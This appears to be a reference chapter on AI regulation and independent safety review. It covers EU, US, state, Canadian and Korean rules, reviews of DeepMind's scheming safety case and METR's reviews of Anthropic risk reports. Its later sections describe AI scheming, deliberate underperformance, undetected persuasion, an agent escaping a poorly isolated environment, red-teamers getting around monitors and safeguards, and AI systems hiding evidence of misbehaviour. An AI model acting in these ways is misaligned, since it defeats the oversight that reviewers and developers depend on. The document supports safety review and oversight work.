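The EU AI Act sorts most systems by what people will use them for. It bans a few uses outright, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. The next tier down is "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is itself a product such as a lift or a medical device, or that helps keep one safe, if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets welfare benefits. The copywriting tool is in neither group, so the Act places almost no requirements on it.

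The company that puts a listed system on the market, called the provider, can take it out of the high-risk group by deciding that it poses no significant risk. This might apply to a system that only does a narrow clerical task or prepares material for a person to assess. It never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider has to write down its reasons before launch, but nobody outside the company has to agree with them.

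Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower group. They found that the Commission had not set out a specific method for calculating risk. The Act's definition of risk doesn't explain how to combine probability with severity. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies looking at severity first, but the definition doesn't stop a provider from starting with a low probability instead.

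High-risk AI systems don't usually need outside review. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers check their own compliance. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), providers that haven't fully applied the EU's official technical standards need a review by a notified body, which is a certification organisation that a member state has approved. For AI in regulated products, whether outside review is needed depends on the existing product law.

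The legal requirements don't match severity very well. A tool that wrongly stopped the benefits of thousands of people could be in class 4 on the sample scale, which calls for review by at least a separate organisation, but the Act lets its provider assess it alone. The prescription agent would get an outside review in Europe, mostly because of the EU's older medical device rules. Those rules grade software partly by the injury a wrong decision could cause, and software that could kill a patient would almost certainly need a notified body's certificate today.

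A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties. For the listed uses, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act generally applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same.

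### General-purpose models in Europe

A use-based list doesn't work for general-purpose models, so the AI Act has separate rules for them. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws below. The developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, but none of these duties requires an outside evaluator. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

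That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own testing, as part of a risk assessment that has to be complete before the model goes on the market. The Code excuses them in two situations:

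- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer must not be able to foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher, and there must be no known difference in design or behaviour that would raise the risk.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, including through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

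The exception for similar models makes sense for a small update. But it is reliable only if the comparison with the older model is sound, so a developer who uses it should be able to show when an outside evaluator last tested that model in full.

Developers could often use the exception for a failed search while evaluators are scarce. A reviewer checking whether a developer properly relied on it would want to see the terms offered in the public call, since few evaluators will apply for a job that offers two weeks of access and no right to publish.

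Even where neither exception applies, the Code calls for outside evaluation of the model, but not of the developer's whole argument for launching it. The Code also applies only to companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can demonstrate compliance another way.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed a short document with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection:

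1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the January date.

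None of this requires a review before a launch. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release three models in the spring and receive its first audit report in the summer without breaking the agreement.

The accord is also vague about the auditor's job, which may not include checking whether the controls are good enough for the harm at stake. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the document has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its text as saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

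### Early access and the Anthropic export controls

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a way for the government to examine some models early (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government develops classified tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days.

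The 30 days run before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The tests concern only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. The order also states that it is not meant to create a licensing or approval requirement.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted access to two AI models anyway. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented, and Lawfare called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

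The letter arrived shortly after the models' release. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic took the models offline, and they returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). DW reported that the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

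For its next launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider launch came after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, made a similar case in Lawfare. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in mid-October that the government still had not published the framework.

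The think tank opposes much of what this administration does, but its description of the incentives seems right. A developer that has watched a competitor lose access to its own product for more than two weeks will hesitate to refuse a request. That pressure is still not a legal duty to have a review. Developers can't look up what the government will test, what result would be good enough, or how to appeal, and outsiders can't check whether the testing was any good. A developer with a very capable model should plan for the government to take an interest before launch, but should not count that as its independent review.

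### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require outside checks for the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two House committees the same day. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

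The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, puts developers in three tiers. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it. All the money thresholds apply to the total over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
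| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

In the yearly audit, an auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. The verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO), would judge whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Only the IVO would be expected to object if a capability threshold were set at the wrong level.

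Under the bill's unusual standard, an IVO would judge safeguards adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the size and probability of both. An IVO could in principle accept a sizeable chance of disaster if the promised benefits were large enough, and the developer would presumably supply most of the evidence about those benefits.

Unlike most launch rules, the bill covers internal use. A very large developer's IVO would have to assess the risks from models that the company uses only internally.

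But a model would not need an IVO's approval before anyone uses it. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months, so a model released the day after one report could be in use for nearly six months before the next. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion of that plan.

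Other provisions would shorten the gap in serious cases. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must submit an extra report within seven days. The government can also order an assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

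To get a licence under the bill, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The government would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licensed one being ready to take on work. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence came as soon as the rules were due, these developers would have until the middle of 2028.

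It would also override much of the state law on the subject. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a ban on state rules about transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The summary has to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

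Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has its own state office and reporting rules, but like SB 53 it relies on disclosure. Publishing an assessment is useful because outsiders can then criticise it, but it doesn't give them access to the model or the evidence, and their criticism can't start before launch day.

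In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have no equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor annually. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

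The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains some sensible protections for the audit:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor work on its premises.
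- The auditor's report has to describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.
- The developer has to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions.

The audit happens once a year, whatever the company releases in between. If a developer skips one of its own required tests before a launch in February 2028 and the auditor discovers this in December, customers will already have been using the model for ten months. The audit might deter the developer from skipping the test, but it can't replace a review before launch.

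The law is mainly a check on whether companies follow their own standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the law's purpose this way. The law specifies some of what a framework must cover, including the risk that a model used internally evades human oversight, but it doesn't set the level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

California's SB 813 concerns the designation of private organisations to verify AI systems, and its AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have its system checked, so a company would be wrong to cite them as evidence that its product had to pass an independent audit.

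### Systems that governments use themselves

Governments have been stricter with their own departments than with AI companies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the clearest example of a rule that ties severity to review. Before a federal department uses a system to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The score puts the system at one of four levels, which correspond to how lasting the effects are likely to be:

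| Level | Score | Likely effects | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | None |
| II | 26–50% | Reversible and short-term | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | Normally at least two experts |

The reviewer can come from another government body, a university, a research organisation or a contractor with the right expertise. The department has to publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into operation. Most of the laws for AI companies don't set this deadline.

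However, a department can sometimes avoid peer review by describing its safeguards well. The questionnaire also covers what the department is doing to reduce the risk, and if those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that scores 28% before the deduction is at level II and needs a peer review, but the deduction moves it to level I, where none is required. An organisation copying the Canadian model could fix this by basing the review requirement on the score before the deduction.

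In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses of AI by federal agencies. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before putting such a system to use, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment that includes the results of an independent review.

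The independent reviewer works for the agency and must not have been directly involved in developing the system, so even a close colleague of the developers could qualify. That would be enough for class 2 on the sample scale. But many high-impact uses could cause a death or a wrongful imprisonment, and those would need review by at least a department with separate management. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements if they give written reasons.

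South Korea requires private companies to classify their AI systems as well. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a company has to work out in advance whether its product is "high-impact" AI, a category that includes uses in health care, hiring, lending and nuclear power. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to decide, but doesn't have to. Having that option is better than leaving the company to interpret a vague definition alone, as the EU does. The Act encourages companies to have high-impact systems certified before offering them, but doesn't require it.

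### What has to happen before first use

None of the American AI rules covered here requires a private company to get an independent review before a system is first used. A developer could train a class 5 model, let its engineers use it for months, and then release it to the public without being required to have an outsider examine the safety argument. It would have to publish its own assessment, and from 2028 it would face a yearly audit under Illinois law. The accord and the executive order encourage outside checks, and the FRONTIER Act would make them continuous for the biggest companies but would not require them before a launch.

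The rules that require a separate reviewer before launch are narrower. Canadian departments must have an outside expert review systems at level II and above. American agencies must have an internal reviewer check high-impact uses. In Europe, regulated products such as riskier medical devices already need review by a notified body, and some biometric systems will from December 2027. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also apply when a company first puts a system into service for its own use, so a company can't avoid them by keeping the system in-house.

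European law comes closest to requiring an independent check of frontier models before release, but it does so only through a voluntary code with two exceptions. It also applies when a model goes on the market, which may be long after the developer starts relying on it.

An organisation that uses severity classes should therefore record the legal category separately and never lower the class because of it. A benefits tool can do just as much harm when the law lets its provider assess it alone, and so can the prescription agent when a state waives its licensing rules. Where the law requires a review, the organisation should check whether that review covers the same questions as its own. A notified body may have examined a medical device thoroughly but assumed that ten hospitals would use it, when the supplier is about to sell it to 200.

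## What the independent review should examine

The law mostly doesn't specify what a review must cover, so an organisation has to write its own instructions for the reviewers. The eight steps below draw largely on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which six outsiders examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published.

### The procedure

1. Fix the decision that the review serves. Nobody can usefully answer "Is the prescription agent safe?", but reviewers can answer "Should ten hospitals start using version 3.2 on 1 March, with a pharmacist approving every order?" They should also find out which harms the safety case covers and who is dealing with the rest. A case about wrong doses can be perfectly sound and leave out stolen patient records.

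2. Obtain a description of the system and its setting. It should cover the model version, instructions, tools, memory, permissions and monitors, as well as the people who set the system's tasks, check its work and can switch it off. If the developer can't supply this, the reviewers should stop and ask for it, because they can't tell which test results apply to the system that is about to launch.

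3. Redo the severity classification before reading the developer's. Each reviewer makes an estimate alone, and then the group compares them. A reviewer who has already read that the worst case is 6 deaths is less likely to arrive at 1,200. The simplest way to arrange this is to send the documents in two batches, with the developer's estimate in the second.

4. Compare harm pathways. The reviewers write their own list and then discuss every pathway that appears on only one of the two. If the developer missed a pathway, it may need new tests. If the reviewers missed one, they may have misunderstood the system. They also check the pathways that the developer excluded against the written rule.

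5. Check whether the tests were run as described. Reviewers rerun a sample of them and compare the raw records with the summary. They look at the prompts, the tools the model had, the version tested, and who set the pass mark and when. A pass mark that somebody chose after seeing the results is worth very little.

6. Test the safeguards. For the agent, reviewers could plant 60 wrong orders among several thousand in a simulated pharmacy queue. If the developer says that pharmacists catch 90% of errors and they catch 30 of the 60, the estimate of residual risk has to change. Reviewers should also look for safeguards that would fail together, such as a dose-checking program and a pharmacist's screen that both read the same faulty record.

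7. Look for arguments that would defeat the safety case. Engineers call these defeaters. Suppose the developer claims that any report of bleeding reaches a physician. A patient with internal bleeding might write about black stools and never use the word "bleeding". The developer then has to produce more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk openly and give reasons.

8. Check the plans for monitoring, shutdown and incident response. Reviewers need to know who may switch the system off without asking anyone, and how long that takes at three in the morning on a Sunday. A drill will tell them more than a written plan. They should also ask how the hospitals would handle 10,000 prescription changes a day without the agent, because staff will hesitate to switch it off if they have no other way to do the work.

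The amount of work in steps 4 to 6 depends on the severity class, as in the sample scale. For example, reviewers of Class 3 systems can start from the developer's list of pathways instead of writing their own.

Recent attempts to defeat safeguards have found weaknesses quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the institute found ways around the model's protections against misuse for hacking "within hours", and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, has tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, and another worked with someone from Redwood Research for three weeks at OpenAI.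 Both exercises revealed vulnerabilities that were new to the companies' defenders or to outside researchers, which is a good reason not to take a monitoring plan on trust.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's safety case, from 2025, concerns the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

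- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about its own circumstances to make use of them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its test results.

If both parts are true, the model can't do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that the goals are good, which would be much harder.

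The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from an AI governance programme, a university and SaferAI, and had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Each read the case alone and wrote down any doubts before the group discussed it.

The reviewers had trouble with the top-level claim before they reached the evidence. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but in the text it mostly discussed harm through scheming and called the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. DeepMind also didn't define severe harm. In another paper, it had written that society should decide what the threshold is. That may be right in principle, but nobody can check whether a model "could not cause severe harm" without knowing whether 50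 deaths would count, so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold.

DeepMind did not rate how critical the system was, so the paper rates it using the three factors from the car industry. It puts severity at the highest level. It rates exposure as substantial even if only DeepMind's staff would use the model, and larger if "internal" meant all of Google. It treats controllability as uncertain because scheming is by definition hard to notice. A system with this profile would face the most demanding checks in aviation or car-making.

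DeepMind based the first part of its argument on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers responded with the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents. These show that ordinary checks can let through a change that does that much damage, which is enough to put the first part in doubt, even though they don't show that a saboteur could have planned the same harm.

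The reviewers also described how a model's surroundings could make up for abilities it lacks. Its instructions or stored notes might contain information it would otherwise have to work out, or an engineer might give it far too much access by mistake. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a poorly isolated environment, and the agent obtains login details and establishes itself on outside computers. The reviewers published this in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach. The details differ, but the resemblance is a good reason to have outsiders write their own list of pathways.

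The second part of the argument depends on the tests, many of which were similar. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought that two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two weakly counted against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

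The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly at the tested behaviours, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The tests also covered only the language model, whereas the reviewers' map of a realistic system had 11 parts, including its memory, its tools and the people who approve its work.

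More tests of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. Engineers typically have to show that a system that can cause severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion. To show that only by watching the system's behaviour, testers would need about three billion trials in a row without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use.

### What the reviewers could not find out

DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from DeepMind. The reviewers otherwise worked from public documents, so they couldn't find out which teams would use the model, what oversight those teams had, or whether DeepMind had kept a record of hazards. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a launch or had written it purely as research.

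The reviewers therefore spent much of their time reconstructing documents that DeepMind may already have had. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. Some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published paper. They also held the case to the standard for a launch decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. To their credit, they praised the case as unusually explicit. DeepMind had itself listed many of the weaknesses they discussed.

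The review is strong evidence that the published argument didn't justify its conclusion. The reviewers didn't say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and their review isn't evidence that it was.

Their list of what developers should provide is probably the most reusable part of the work:

| To check | Reviewers need |
|---|---|
| The argument | Each claim with its evidence, the parts the developer thinks are weakest, and what would overturn the conclusion |
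| The system | The exact version, its settings, tools and permissions, who will use it, and for what |
| The hazards | A log of hazards with causes and severity, the level of risk the developer considers tolerable, and an estimate of residual risk |
| The tests | The full design, prompts, pass marks and the reasons for them, any human scores used for comparison, and what testers did to bring out the model's full ability |
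| The controls | Logs, output from monitors, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the controls were switched on |

Ideally, reviewers should also be able to run their own tests and change the prompts or settings. Some material has to stay secret, such as the design of a monitor that attackers would like to evade. The developer should still say that this material exists, explain how the argument depends on it, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

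### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had far more access at Anthropic than the six reviewers had at DeepMind. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked METR to review its risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases.

The earliest example was about sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Both the report and the review changed during the exchange, and METR agreed with the conclusion.

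The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again saw the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR thought the evidence was generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one it received on 3 March, so readers can compare its opinion of each, whereas the DeepMind reviewers had no second round.

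METR was much less satisfied with another Anthropic report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by speeding up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

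METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported after Anthropic proposed changes.

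It is useful that METR judged the risk separately from the developer's argument. A reviewer who reports only "we agree that the risk is low" hides that the developer's argument failed. But METR was reassured by months of public use. Someone reviewing the model before launch, with the same report, would have had METR's doubts and less evidence to settle them.

In August 2026, Anthropic published another report, and METR reviewed two sections of it with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change any conclusions.

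The other review, about automated research, was part of the deepest investigation at Anthropic that METR has described. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation. They had internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold that called for extra protections. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had promised to have these protections in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the August report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic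 risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed this early warning threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times).

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy.

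Even if the redactions were justified, readers may still have to rely on METR's judgment. The terms at least allowed METR to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. That is a sensible minimum for any confidential review, because it lets readers tell a conclusion with hidden support from one with no support.

The timing was a bigger limitation. METR published its opinion of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also covered models that were already in use. Those reviews changed what Anthropic wrote about the risk and what the public knew, but they came too late to inform the original decisions to use the models.

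### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could describe all of this work, from a reading of public documents to 11 weeks with internal data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit can support. (They use "audit" broadly enough to include what this reference calls a safety review.)

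| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, a limited attempt to break the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the systems; safety cases, log samples, records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checks for deliberate underperformance, interviews across the company | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
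| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view inside all models | Continuing oversight, with authority to examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Constant verification designed to catch active deception | No |

Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment and so have some interest in the demand for it, but the distinctions are still useful.

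The DeepMind review took four person-months but would fall short of AAL-1, because the reviewers had almost no information that wasn't public. With more time, they would have analyzed the published argument better, but they still wouldn't have known what DeepMind's monitors recorded.

As of December 2026, AAL-1 is clearly feasible, and METR's November review suggests that much of AAL-2 is too. That review matched AAL-2 in length, use of internal data and interviews. But it addressed only one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit also examines the company's broader safety practices. The review shows that a company can give this much access, but not that anyone can yet carry out a full AAL-2 audit.

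AAL-3 is closer than it was. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This access depends on company policy, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to pursue any concern for years. AAL-4 still looks infeasible, because auditors would need a reliable way to account for everything a company does with its computers.

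On a severity scale like the sample one, an organisation could reasonably ask for AAL-1 at class 4 and AAL-2 at class 5. If the reviewers can't reach the required level, they should state the level they did reach. The organisation shouldn't move the system down a class to make the review look sufficient.

### Errors of scope

Even a careful review can be right about what it examined and wrong about the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four common forms:

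- Auditing the best-behaved system. A company usually runs many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions. Reviewers might approve the prescription agent that hospitals buy, while the developer's engineers use a version with no dose limits to repair real patient records.
- Settings that change after the review. The model can stay exactly the same while somebody adds a tool, loosens a filter or edits the instructions. Suppose pharmacists complain about too many warnings, and the hospital raises the threshold for showing one. A review from March may no longer describe the system in June.
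- Safe parts that are unsafe together. One agent might write orders accurately, and another might produce good summaries of patients' records. If pharmacists start checking orders against the summaries, they may never see a kidney result that the second agent left out for brevity.
- Guarding the wrong boundary. A company can protect its public product well and its research computers poorly. If someone steals the model from those computers, they can run it without any of the filters that the reviewers tested.

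To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This makes sense for a frontier developer, whose most dangerous model may be one that outsiders have never heard of. A hospital buying one agent can't audit the whole company that made it, but the hospital's reviewers can list the versions, settings and connections they didn't examine, so that nobody assumes the review covered them.

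Reviewers should also state what changes would make their conclusion no longer valid. For the agent, even a change in the warning threshold might be enough. DeepMind said its safety case would hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it didn't tie this to any measurable condition. That is risky when the company is working to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case. Planning and understanding its surroundings, for example, make a model more useful but also better at scheming.

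### Signs of a hollow review

A respected reviewer can write a long report after testing very little. Anyone judging the review afterwards should look at four things.

The developer may have chosen all the tests. It will prefer tests it knows how to run, and it has probably already fixed the problems they reveal. Reviewers should be free to add their own tests and change the pass marks. They should also ask for the results of every relevant test the developer ran, including those left out of the safety case. If a developer ran 20 tests and reported only the 12 with good results, the overall picture would be wrong even if all 12 results were accurate.

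The version that launches may differ from the one reviewers tested, sometimes for a good reason, as when OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's protections after the UK institute got around them. But a fix can fail or break something else, so somebody has to test the fixed version too. The report should identify the exact model and settings, and a reviewer should compare them with the live system on launch day. Where reviewers can't inspect the files, Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, patterns in a model's outputs that help show whether two copies are the same.

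Reviewers may have had no access to records of failures. Requesting these records can help even before anyone reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its own search had missed. That set led it to the fourth break-in by its models.

A random sample of transcripts is better than one the developer selects, but it won't reliably find rare failures. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious failure, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one. Reviewers also need the developer's incident list and the ability to search the records themselves. They should check that the system under review can't alter those records, since METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

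Finally, the reviewers may have had too little time. Two reviewers with ten working days each have about one person-month between them, a quarter of what a single round of the DeepMind review took. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, because the developer needs time to answer questions and the reviewers need time to examine the answers.

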